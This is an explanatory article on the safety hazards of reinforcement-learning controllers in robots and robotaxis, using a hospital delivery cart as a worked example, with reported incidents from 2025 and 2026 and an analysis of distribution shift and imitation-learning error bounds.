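# Safety risks of reinforcement-learning systems in physical products, and their link to robustness

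## How reinforcement learning gets into a physical product

Reinforcement learning trains a control program by trial and error. Engineers define a score for good behaviour, let the program try actions (usually in a simulator), and adjust it to do more of what scored well. The method now shapes how some commercial machines move, including four-legged inspection robots, humanoids and cars with driver assistance.

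These machines have weight and speed and often work near people, so a bad action can injure somebody. A common worry is that a controller will do well in training and then fail when the floor, the load or the people around it differ from what it trained on. Engineers call the ability to keep performing under such differences *robustness*. How far robustness and safety are the same problem depends partly on what the learned part of a product controls, which varies a lot from one machine to the next.

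### The basics, with a delivery cart

A cart that carries parcels down a hospital corridor, for example, must stop before it reaches a person. Its *state* is whatever matters about its situation at one moment: its speed, the distance left to go, and the distance to the nearest person ahead. Ten times a second, the cart takes an *action*, which here means setting a target speed. The state then changes, partly by chance, since somebody may step out of a doorway. The *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to each step, say −1 for every second on the way and −1,000 for touching a person. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of a decision problem.

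The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the cart senses into an action. The *return* is the total reward over one trip, or *episode*. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high average return. It runs many simulated trips, checks which actions led to better returns than expected, and changes the network's weights to make those actions more likely.

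Physics limits what any policy can do. Tyres can slow the cart at a rate of at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the floor and g is gravity (9.81 m/s²). A cart that brakes this hard from speed v travels a distance of

v²/(2μg)

before it stops. The mass cancels out, and the formula ignores any delay before the brakes bite. On a dry floor with μ = 0.5, the cart needs 0.41 m to stop from 2 m/s and 0.92 m from 3 m/s.

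Now suppose that the corridor is 60 m long and that on one trip in twenty somebody steps out 0.6 m ahead of the cart. At a steady 3 m/s the trip takes 20 seconds, but the cart hits that person, so the average return is about −20 − 1,000/20 = −70. At 2 m/s the trip takes 30 seconds and the cart always stops in time, so the return is about −30. Training will therefore lead the cart to drive at 2 m/s rather than 3 m/s. An even better speed is the highest one from which the cart can stop within 0.6 m, which is √(2 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 0.6), or about 2.4 m/s, and gives a return of about −25. The best policy by this measure drives as fast as it can while still just stopping in time on the training floor, because the reward gives no credit for spare distance.

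Policies in real robots can be quite narrow. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe one they trained for Spot, a four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, the network receives 48 numbers, which are the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the commanded velocity, the angle and speed of each of twelve joints, and the network's own previous output. It returns a target position for each joint, and a short formula converts these into motor torques. The reward increases when the robot matches the commanded velocity and decreases for slipping feet, hard footfalls, tilting and large torques. None of the 48 numbers encodes where a person is, so whoever or whatever sends the velocity command must keep the robot clear of people.

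### Spot

Spot is also the best-documented case of a maker adding reinforcement learning to a product that already worked. Its maker, Boston Dynamics, sells it mainly for industrial inspection. It weighs 33.8 kg with its battery (Robocho, *Boston Dynamics Spot*) and costs about $100,000 to $300,000 depending on equipment (Estrada, 2026, *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*).

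For years, Boston Dynamics' robot Spot walked using *model predictive control* (MPC). An MPC controller uses a physical model of the robot to predict its upcoming movement, and optimizes that prediction to choose the current action. According to the company's March 2024 post *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, Spot evaluated dozens of these predictions in under a millisecond, each with a different pattern of steps, and used the one with the best score. The robots averaged hundreds of hours between falls.

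Boston Dynamics changed Spot's controller partly because running dozens of predictions in parallel took up much of the onboard computer's time and energy. Also, whenever engineers found a new way for Spot to fall, they had to rework the scoring function, which could make the robot worse in other situations without their noticing. The company's example was a customer site where Spot has to step over the edge of a container for liquids onto a floor that may be wet or greasy. A Boston Dynamics patent application, *Robotic Step Timing and Sequencing Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attributes the weakness to such combinations. Engineers had built separate gait controllers for hurdles, stairs, slippery floors and other terrain, which worked well on one terrain at a time but could falter when several difficulties came together.

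The learned policy took over only part of Spot's control. The patent application describes possible designs, which may differ from the shipped one. In these, a neural network sets the timing of steps, the order in which the feet touch the ground, and a factor that scales the robot's speed. Hand-designed software still plans the body's path around obstacles. A single MPC still calculates where each foot should land and how the body should accelerate, and other conventional controllers drive the legs. Engineers can first train the network to copy the older gait controllers, then use reinforcement learning to try to improve on them.

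Boston Dynamics trained the policy on more than a million simulations, randomly varying stair dimensions, terrain roughness and ground friction, a technique called domain randomization. The simulated robot earned reward for following navigation commands, not falling and not bumping its body into things. Engineers then tested the policy in increasingly difficult simulated scenarios, for instance lowering the friction to find the slipperiest floor the robot could cross reliably. They also checked that improving performance in some scenarios had not worsened it in hundreds of others.

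The policy then went onto real robots. The company keeps a test fleet walking day and night, indoors and outdoors, over stairs and different floor materials and in simulated weather. Together the robots walk more than 2,000 hours a week, equivalent to about twelve robots walking nonstop. The company puts the time between falls in the "hundreds" of hours. If it were 400 hours, for example, the fleet would have about five falls a week. The first use of these hours is to supply failures to learn from, and how much safety they can prove is a statistical question.

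Engineers try to recreate each fall in the simulator. If they can, they add it to the training or evaluation set and retrain the policy. Boston Dynamics says this hardens the policy against "failure modes we've already seen". Engineers can't use this method for falls that depend on something missing from the simulator, and those falls may well be more worrying.

The new policy reached customers in software release 4.0. Boston Dynamics reported that Spot had become less likely to fall, even on extremely slick or irregular surfaces. This is plausible given the testing, but the size of the improvement is unknown because the post gives no new figure for the hours between falls.

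Customers can also bypass the hand-designed layers. Boston Dynamics sells a research licence that gives direct control of the joints, and Miller and colleagues used it to run the 48-number policy on a real Spot. Their robot reached 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of the standard controller. The 2025 *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* require buyers of this licence to acknowledge that such programming may make the robot behave unexpectedly. The same terms bar the use of Spot in homes or near children, except as the documentation provides. *Boston Dynamics is testing Spot as a package delivery robot* (Popa, 2026) describes trials in which Spot, fitted with a conveyor belt, does roughly the same job as the delivery cart, carrying parcels from a van to the front door. Home delivery may make the restriction harder to maintain.

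### Frozen, updated and still learning

Some policies change after the product is sold, and others do not. The simplest arrangement is a *frozen* policy, in which the maker fixes the network's weights before the product leaves the factory and they stay the same for its lifetime. The machine will wear and its surroundings will change, but it will still map sensor readings to actions using the rule the maker tested.

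With an *updated* policy, the company collects data from machines in use, retrains centrally and sends out new weights. Spot works this way, as does Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers the car while a human driver supervises. The release notes in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* list reinforcement learning on hard examples from the customer fleet, to improve behaviour at complicated traffic lights, and added rewards for "better proactive safety" involving small animals. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) lists another upgrade to the reinforcement-learning stage in June 2026. Both the training data and the reward can therefore change between versions without any visible change to the car. A hospital might find that an update has raised its cart's speed from 2.0 m/s to 2.4 m/s and its stopping distance from 0.41 m to 0.59 m.

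Some updates need no installation. The models that interpret Spot's inspection images run in the cloud, so Boston Dynamics can improve them without updating the customer's software. These models don't control the robot's legs, but the same technique could be used to update models that do.

A *continually learning* policy keeps changing on the machine itself. Google's *Agile and Intelligent Locomotion via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early research example, a legged robot that began with random actions, fitted a model of its own movement to the results, used the model to plan, and refitted it as more data came in. Because one missed step could make the robot fall or overheat a motor, the engineers built the learning around a stable stepping motion. Boston Dynamics and Tesla describe a more conservative approach, in which customers' machines supply data and the learning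 happens at the company.

### Which products use it

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a 2024 survey, grades methods from level 0 (tested only in simulation) through laboratory and field trials to level 5 (running on commercial products). Spot's walking policy is at level 5. Much of what robot videos show is at a lower level or relies on methods other than reinforcement learning.

Walking came first because a floor is easy to simulate. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, quotes the robotics executive Brian Machado: "the floor doesn't do anything." Because it doesn't respond to the robot, millions of virtual steps carry over fairly well to real ones. A hammer is harder to simulate because the forces and friction between hand and handle have to be right, and a technique that exploits a small error in the simulation will fail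 on a real nail. For most handling tasks, companies therefore either pay people to demonstrate the task, by doing it themselves or by steering a robot through it, or put an imperfect robot to work and let it improve by trial and error. Learning from demonstrations is called *imitation learning*, and it needs no reward.

Humanoids often combine the two methods. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes System 0, a whole-body controller that the company trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and then with reinforcement learning in simulation. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In a dishwasher-loading demonstration, it keeps the robot upright while the robot reaches and carries. The Decoder pointed out that Figure released neither error rates nor the number of attempts behind the footage, so the demonstration is evidence that the method can work but gives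 little indication of how often it does. Figure's earlier model, described in Figure AI's *Helix*, controlled only the upper body. It is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

Buyers of humanoids divide the work in a similar way. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* describes a project that trained its own reinforcement-learning policy for the legs of a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, and controlled the arms with a separate method. A robot like this walks using a learned policy that its manufacturer neither wrote nor tested.

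Self-driving systems in cars seem to learn mostly by imitation. In *Article 39*, a page on why FSD (Supervised) does not fit an international regulation for driver assistance, Tesla describes the core of the system as a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". The reinforcement learning mentioned in the release notes is one stage of training. If such a car brakes late, the cause could be the human examples, the reward or the interaction of the two, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

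Industrial control is the area where the use of reinforcement learning in products is hardest to establish. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) lists industrial automation as one of four major application areas, alongside locomotion, manipulation and autonomous navigation, but active research doesn't show that products are on sale. Most robots at work today belong to an older generation. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, mostly single-purpose machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars.

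The new machines are few compared with those 5 million, but their number is growing fast. International Business Times' *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* (2026) reports that Spot has carried out 90,000 inspections for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which is now extending the robot's use to factories worldwide. Estrada reported that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has committed to deploying about 50,000 robots in Hyundai and Kia facilities.

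For humanoids, nobody has an agreed count. Estimates for 2025 run from just over 13,000 shipped, the figure from the research firm Omdia that Fortune (2026) cited, to about 18,000 from its competitor IDC, which appears in BriefGlance's *Unitree Claims 5,500 Humanoid Robots Shipped, Igniting Market Race*. The spread is wider for the first half of 2026:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
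| --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | more than 30,000, from Chinese vendors alone |

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists these three figures together. They differ partly because the sources count different robots. Unitree leaves its wheeled two-armed robots out of its humanoid total, and a Morgan Stanley forecast, reported on a Shanghai Stock Exchange page (2026), excludes prototypes, trial units and robots that makers keep for their own use. Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Projections for the whole of 2026 range from Counterpoint's 50,000 or more to the roughly 82,000 that Rachman and colleagues cite.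 All of these figures count robots regardless of the software that controls them.

Where the robots go matters more for safety than the exact total. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that entertainment, performance, data production and research together accounted for more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, against 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. A factory can fence off a robot and train the staff who work beside it, but visitors to a theme park, many of them children, have had no training.

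## Why a learned controller in a physical product is a distinctive hazard

A heavy machine that moves among untrained visitors is dangerous whatever controls it. The case for treating a learned controller as a hazard of its own kind rests on six premises:

1. Its errors release physical energy near people, who often cannot undo the damage.
2. It acts within milliseconds, so nobody can review each action.
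3. Switching it off is not always safe.
4. Nobody wrote its behaviour down, so nobody can inspect it line by line.
5. Rare events cause most of the harm.
6. The maker copies one policy to a whole fleet, so many machines can fail together.

Many products meet two or three of these conditions. The argument depends on the combination, because one problem often rules out the usual remedy for another. For example, an off switch is a poor remedy for fast errors in a machine that falls over when it loses power.

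### Energy near people

A moving body has kinetic energy ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. If the delivery cart weighs 80 kg with its parcels, it has about 230 joules at 2.4 m/s, as much as a 10 kg weight that has fallen more than two metres. Spot has about twice that at 5.2 m/s, the speed Miller and colleagues achieved with it. A collision transfers only part of this energy, but that part can be enough to cause a lasting injury.

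Designers can and should reduce the energy. At half the speed, the cart has a quarter of the kinetic energy, but it takes twice as long to deliver anything. Buyers also want robots that can lift and carry, so there is a limit to how slow and weak makers can make them.

### Actions too fast to review

Miller and colleagues' policy for Spot chooses a new action every 20 milliseconds, but a supervisor with a finger on the stop button needs perhaps a second to notice trouble and press it. A cart moving at 2.4 m/s travels 2.4 m in that second and another 0.6 m while braking, so the supervisor can protect only people at least 3 m ahead.

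Instead of reviewing every action, people can approve the slower decisions, such as whether to cross a junction, and leave the rest to the machine. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before they go (Waymo, 2025). During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many of them requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Human review can work for decisions that can be delayed, provided that not too many arrive at once, but not for those that must be immediate, such as how a walking robot with one foot in the air should move next.

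### Why stopping may be unsafe

An off switch is useful if the machine has a *safe state*, a condition it can stay in without harming anyone. The delivery cart can usually reach one by braking and standing still, unless it would block a fire door. Cutting power to a standing humanoid does not put it in a safe state, because it needs constant small corrections to stay upright. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, its fall releases about 530 joules, more than twice the energy of the moving cart. A four-legged robot is lower and steadier, and can fold its legs under itself.

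Whether a car can stop safely depends on the road. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move, GDN Online reported. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Gioino (2026) wrote that cars had stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries. Caixin Global (2026) mentioned minor collisions and a suspected system failure that had triggered safety stops. If that account is right, the cars stopped as their designers intended, and stopping created the danger. Such stops could do more harm in a disaster. After the San Francisco power cut, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block roads during an earthquake, flood or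 fire.

Engineers can design a gentler stop, such as having a humanoid crouch before it powers down or a car pull over. But crouching needs balance, and pulling over needs working sensors and steering, so the fault that makes the manoeuvre necessary may also prevent it.

### Behaviour nobody wrote

An engineer can inspect every weight in a neural network, but no single weight represents the rule "brake for children". *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting loss of formal guarantees. Control theory traditionally starts from a model of the machine and gives guarantees for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning traditionally starts from data, which makes it very adaptable.

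Line-by-line inspection of hand-written controllers also had limits, however. Probably nobody could have predicted a robot's every movement by reading the hand-written code that Figure's System 0 replaced. Spot's old controller chose its steps by optimization, so those steps weren't written in its code either. Engineers also don't need to understand how a frozen network works to test it in millions of simulated situations.

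Engineers can find the assumptions in older control software. If a model predictive controller assumes a friction coefficient of 0.5, that number is somewhere in the code or its settings. An engineer who learns that the floor is wet can work out what will go wrong and change the number. A learned policy may depend just as heavily on a friction coefficient of 0.5 without the number appearing anywhere. Engineers usually fix the policy by retraining it, which can also change its behaviour in other situations. This makes a learned policy harder to inspect and correct, though the difference is one of degree.

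### Rare events

A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, as Rachman and colleagues say, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them go wrong.

Most of those 100 mistakes will be harmless. A foot lands slightly off, and the policy corrects it a few hundredths of a second later. Estimating injuries from the percentage therefore also requires an estimate of how often a mistake hurts a person. If one mistake in 10,000 does, the robot injures somebody about every 100 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots injures about ten people a day. To injure only one person in ten years, the robot would have to be right about 99.97% of the time, and the fleet would still injure about 100 people a year. A demonstration, or even a week of trouble-free use, is too short to distinguish between these levels of reliability.

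Rare events also have little effect on the average return, which reinforcement learning maximizes. At 2.4 m/s the cart's return is about −25. If somebody steps out on one trip in 1,000 instead of one in twenty, the average return at 3 m/s is −20 − 1,000/1,000 = −21. This is higher, so training now favours the speed at which the cart hits the person. In a hospital group whose carts make 1,000 trips a day, this means about one collision a day. The designer can raise the penalty, but needs to know roughly how rare the event is to choose a sensible one. The simulated trips must also include enough of these events for the policy to learn from.

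### One policy, many machines

Suppose that each of 1,000 carts breaks down on average one day in 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, about one cart stops per day, and the chance of ten or more stopping on the same day is about one in nine million. If a fault in the shared software causes all the breakdowns, all 1,000 carts stop together on about one day in 1,000, and none stop on the other days. Both cases average one breakdown per day, but a hospital is unlikely to have enough porters on call to replace all 1,000 carts at once.

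Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 because of a fault. The cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue driving at speed, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (Tuoi Tre News, *Waymo to recall over 3,800 robotaxis*, 2026). Some drove past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The known incidents happened in San Francisco and Phoenix, but every recalled car had the defect (ABC11, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

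One software update can correct a fault in thousands of cars, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. Over many years, this advantage may well outweigh the harm from faults shared across a fleet. But somebody has to notice a fault before it can be repaired, and until then the whole fleet runs with it. Machines that fail together can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, commented on pictures of some robotaxis blocking others during the San Francisco power cut. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator's system treats each car as independent.

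### The same mistake in four machines

A learned walking robot that treats the place where a child is standing as empty floor will put its foot there, with no person checking the decision and no fence keeping the child away. If a chatbot makes the same mistake and tells a nurse that the corridor is clear, the nurse can look before acting. If an image classifier labels the child as background, the harm depends on how the label is used. The error matters a lot if the label controls a car's brakes and hardly at all if it sorts holiday photos. An industrial arm with a fixed program swings through the space whether or not a child is there, but a fence keeps the child out.

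| | Chatbot | Caged arm, fixed program | Image classifier | Learned walking robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases energy near people | No | Yes, inside a fence | No | Yes |
| Acts too fast for review | Seldom matters | Yes | Depends on its use | Yes |
| Stopping can be unsafe | No | Seldom | Depends on its use | Yes, especially on two legs |
| Nobody wrote the behaviour | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
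| Rare errors dominate harm | Often | Yes | Depends on its use | Yes |
| Many copies share a fault | Yes | Partly, as sites program their own tasks | Yes | Yes |

Caged industrial robot arms are the most useful comparison because they have killed people even without learned controllers. In *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, Posch (2026) describes how Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a robot's safety fence in 1981. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but because he climbed over it, the arm kept running and crushed him while his colleagues, who didn't know the controls, looked on. In the United States in 1984, an operator crossed a safety rail to clear away scrap metal, and the back end of a robot killed him. He had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

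A hand-written program therefore does not guarantee safety. But engineers know everywhere an arm bolted to the floor can reach, and can put a fence around that area. Both men died after getting past the barrier. The area a walking robot can reach moves with it, and in a shop or hospital that area includes customers or patients.

Most of the six premises also apply to machines without learned controllers. Energy, speed and the importance of rare events are common to powerful machines in general. Stopping is dangerous for any machine that balances, drives in traffic or holds something, whether or not it learns. Copies of any software share its faults. Learned controllers differ because no programmer wrote their behaviour, which is as true of policies trained by imitation as of those trained by reinforcement learning.

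Reinforcement learning adds two hazards of its own. First, it maximizes an average score, so the cart keeps no spare distance and rare collisions hardly count. The score may also be the wrong one. Second, it learns by trying actions, including bad ones, whereas an imitation learner can start from examples of people doing the job properly.

### Injuries, recalls and near misses in 2025 and 2026

The published evidence does not show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning caused any of the following cases, and in several it suggests that a person using a remote control was the cause.

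On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class was standing around a Unitree humanoid robot at a science museum in Xiangyang. According to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), the robot approached under a staff member's control, took two steps, raised a leg and spun. Its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. She lost four milk teeth, needed stitches, and has had five laser treatments for a scar that may never fully disappear. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. Local authorities gave reporters a similar explanation and said the robot was in a test rehearsal at the time, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026).

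The girl's family asked for the robot's run logs and an investigation report. More than nine months after the accident, nobody had produced either, and the parties settled a few days later. A learned policy may have kept the robot balanced during the kick, but outsiders cannot tell without the logs. Whether it did may not matter much, since a policy that carried out the operator's command perfectly would have done the same damage.

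Two similar accidents happened at shows without physical barriers, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall suddenly left its preset path, moved towards the audience, and knocked over and bruised an elderly person. In Urumqi in June, a humanoid performing martial arts kicked a boy in the stomach. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the Urumqi robot as probably a Unitree G1 and lists the exact cause as not established. The Chengdu accident looks most like a controller failure because the robot left its preset path, but a slipping foot, a wrong estimate of its position or an operator's mistake could also explain the reported facts.

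In March 2026, a humanoid robot dancing in a shopping mall in Shaanxi hit a child in the face and kept dancing. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes this to inadequate safety measures and an AI malfunction, but that explanation comes from a machine-generated summary. A robot that plays back a dance and cannot sense people would have done the same while working as designed.

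These shows have few rules. A manager at an amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that the industry has no common standard, that keeping robots on a stage or behind tape is voluntary, and that anyone who can afford a robot can start a business. Industrial arms, by contrast, have an international standard, ISO 10218. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

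The control method is clear in one accident, from December 2025. *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* (Lam, 2025) describes a Unitree G1 that was copying the movements of an engineer in a motion-capture suit. While he and the robot were facing the same way, the engineer chose to kick, and the robot faithfully copied the movement, kicking him in the groin.

Other incidents only damaged property. In August 2026, during practice for a robot sports competition in Beijing, a sprinting humanoid ran past the finish line at full speed, hit a padded wall and fell over, throwing sparks. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, also describes a new Unitree robot that failed to slow down and hit an electrical box. The competition required autonomous runs, but it is unclear whether the robots had learned controllers or whether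 their training included braking. Stopping from a sprint is hard with any controller because friction limits braking. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a runner at 10 m/s needs at least 10 m to stop.

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the steel door. He also says that a robot in an impact test hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull, and that the company more or less abandoned work on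 an emergency stop. Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are false. Even if the punch happened as he describes, the allegation doesn't show which part of the robot's software or hardware malfunctioned.

Delivery robots, the closest real machines to the hospital cart, have also led to legal claims. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (July 2026) reported that a parking attendant was suing Starship Technologies over a robot that allegedly knocked her down in autumn 2023. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) mentions a New Jersey cyclist who plans to sue after a robot allegedly hit him. Neither allegation establishes what the robot's controller did or how its maker trained it.

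The robotaxi failures are better explained, but the explanations don't point to reinforcement learning either. In Wuhan, police cited a "system failure" while the investigation was ongoing. In San Francisco, confirmation requests backed up. The Waymo recall comes closest to a fault in learned behaviour, because the software could not recognize freeway construction zones and ramp closures. But recognizing a closed ramp is a different task from deciding how to drive, and engineers often train recognition without reinforcement learning.

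### Simulation and human error

For the products on sale, the dangerous trial and error of reinforcement learning happens largely in simulation, where Spot can fall thousands of times without hurting anyone. But a simulator contains only the dangers its designers included, and every policy eventually has to run on a real machine, where people may be nearby. The accident in Xiangyang happened during a rehearsal with children standing around the robot, and the sprinters in Beijing crashed in practice. Some policies also continue to learn on real hardware, which is why Brunke and colleagues want safety guarantees during learning as well as for the finished policy.

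Human operators also make mistakes, and the museum blamed at least one of the accidents above on the operator. If a learned controller injured fewer people than human workers doing the same job, that would be a strong reason to use it, even if it still injured some. But the comparison has to cover the whole system, because when a robot has a remote control, either the machine or the person operating it can fail.

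Even if carts with a learned policy injured fewer people than porters do, they would still share faults. If one cart hits somebody, every cart with the same software may do so in the same circumstances, whereas a collision caused by a tired porter is little evidence about other porters. The hospital therefore has good reason to slow all the carts down until engineers find the cause.

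## Distribution shift when the agent acts on the world

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained in and those it is used in. For example, an image classifier trained on summer photographs may do badly on snowy ones. But its answers do not affect its inputs, so mislabeling one photograph does not change which one it receives next.

The cart's inputs depend on what it did before. If it steers slightly left, its next camera image comes from slightly further left. The probability of a particular trip is a product:

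p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here p(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the world then moves to state s′. The distribution can shift if the starting states change, if the world responds differently, or if the policy changes, since a different policy visits different states. The policy and the world's response both act at every step, 300 times on a 30-second trip, so a small difference in either has many chances to affect the trip.

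### A floor that training left out

Suppose the simulator draws the floor's friction coefficient at random from 0.4 upwards, and the trained cart drives at 2 m/s. On the most slippery training floor, it stops in 2²/(2 × 0.4 × 9.81) = 0.51 m, just short of a person who steps out 0.6 m ahead. On a soapy floor, where the coefficient might be 0.1, the cart needs 2.04 m to stop and is still moving at 1.7 m/s when it reaches the person.

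To stop within 0.6 m on the soapy floor, the cart would have to drive no faster than 1.1 m/s. One possible policy slows the cart to that speed when its wheels slip badly, and another does not respond to slipping. If the wheels never slip that badly on the training floors, both policies earn the same return, so training does not favour the safer one. Training did not constrain the cart's behaviour on the soapy floor, which is a side effect of weights fitted to other floors.

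The side effect can be harmless. Miller and colleagues trained their Spot policy with static friction between 0.3 and 1.0, then ran the robot over plexiglass covered in soap and water. It recovered from slips, and once stayed upright after a knee hit the ground. They give no friction coefficient for the wet plates, so it is unclear whether this surface was outside the training range. A legged robot can also often recover with a quick step, whereas a cart that detects the soap 0.6 m from a person has no good options left.

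### Six places where shift enters

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark published in October, classifies distribution shifts by where they enter the loop between the policy and the world. The cart examples are illustrations.

| Where shift enters | What differs in use | Example on the cart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics | How the world responds to the same action in the same state | The floor is wet, so braking takes longer |
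| Observations | What the policy senses | A dirty distance sensor reads 0.3 m too far |
| Actions | What the machine does with a command | Worn brakes deliver half the braking that the policy requests |
| Reward or cost | The feedback used for learning or for judging safety | The switch that records collisions sticks |
| Timing | When sensing and acting happen | A busy computer applies the brakes 0.2 s late |
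| Meaning of the scene | What the things in view are, or where the goal is | A patient is lying on the floor, and everybody in training stood up |

At 2 m/s, braking 0.2 s late adds 0.4 m to the stopping distance, nearly as much as the 0.51 m braking distance on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4. For a walking robot, a delay may instead cause a fall, because a late correction can push the body the wrong way.

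Reward shift affects behavior less directly. A frozen policy doesn't use its reward signal after deployment, so the stuck switch doesn't change how the cart drives today. But it does hide collisions from the maker, and if the maker retrains on the fleet's data, the next version learns that those collisions carry no penalty.

The boundaries between types of shift aren't sharp. Chen and colleagues count random sensor noise as an observation shift but image blur as a semantic one, although both degrade what the policy sees. One physical cause can also produce several shifts. A wet floor lengthens the cart's braking distance and may also reflect the ceiling lights into its camera. Chen and colleagues found combined shifts more damaging than any of the individual shifts. Shifts also differ in timing. Tyres wear gradually, puddles come and go, and a person trying to fool the cart can choose the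 worst moment.

### Shift that the policy causes itself

A policy can meet unfamiliar conditions even if the world hasn't changed since training. The clearest case is imitation learning. Suppose the cart learns to steer from recordings of porters, who keep their carts near the middle of the corridor. The recordings therefore contain few examples of how to steer back from the wall. If the learned policy makes a small error, the cart ends up 20 cm off course, where the recordings contain fewer examples. The next error is then likely to be larger and to take the cart somewhere with fewer examples still.

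Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps, and let every step cost between 0 and 1. The learner copies an expert from a fixed set of demonstrations. In the states that the expert visits, it chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. If J is the expected total cost of a trip, then

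J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound is quadratic in T because the theorem assumes nothing about the learner's behaviour in states the expert never visits. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the learner never recovers and incurs the maximum cost of 1 on each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards. Multiplying this total cost by the probability and summing over all t gives an expected extra cost of at most T²ε.

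For a cart that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 1,000 steps, the numbers are:

| Steps in the trip | Expected bad steps if every error lasts one step | Expected bad steps if the cart never recovers | Bound T²ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (10 seconds) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 300 (30 seconds) | 0.3 | 41 | 90 |
| 600 (1 minute) | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |

Doubling the trip from 300 to 600 steps multiplies the expected number of bad steps by about 3.6 if the cart cannot recover, and by two if it recovers at once. In every row, the cart would score 99.9% accuracy on a test that replays the porters' recordings and checks its choices.

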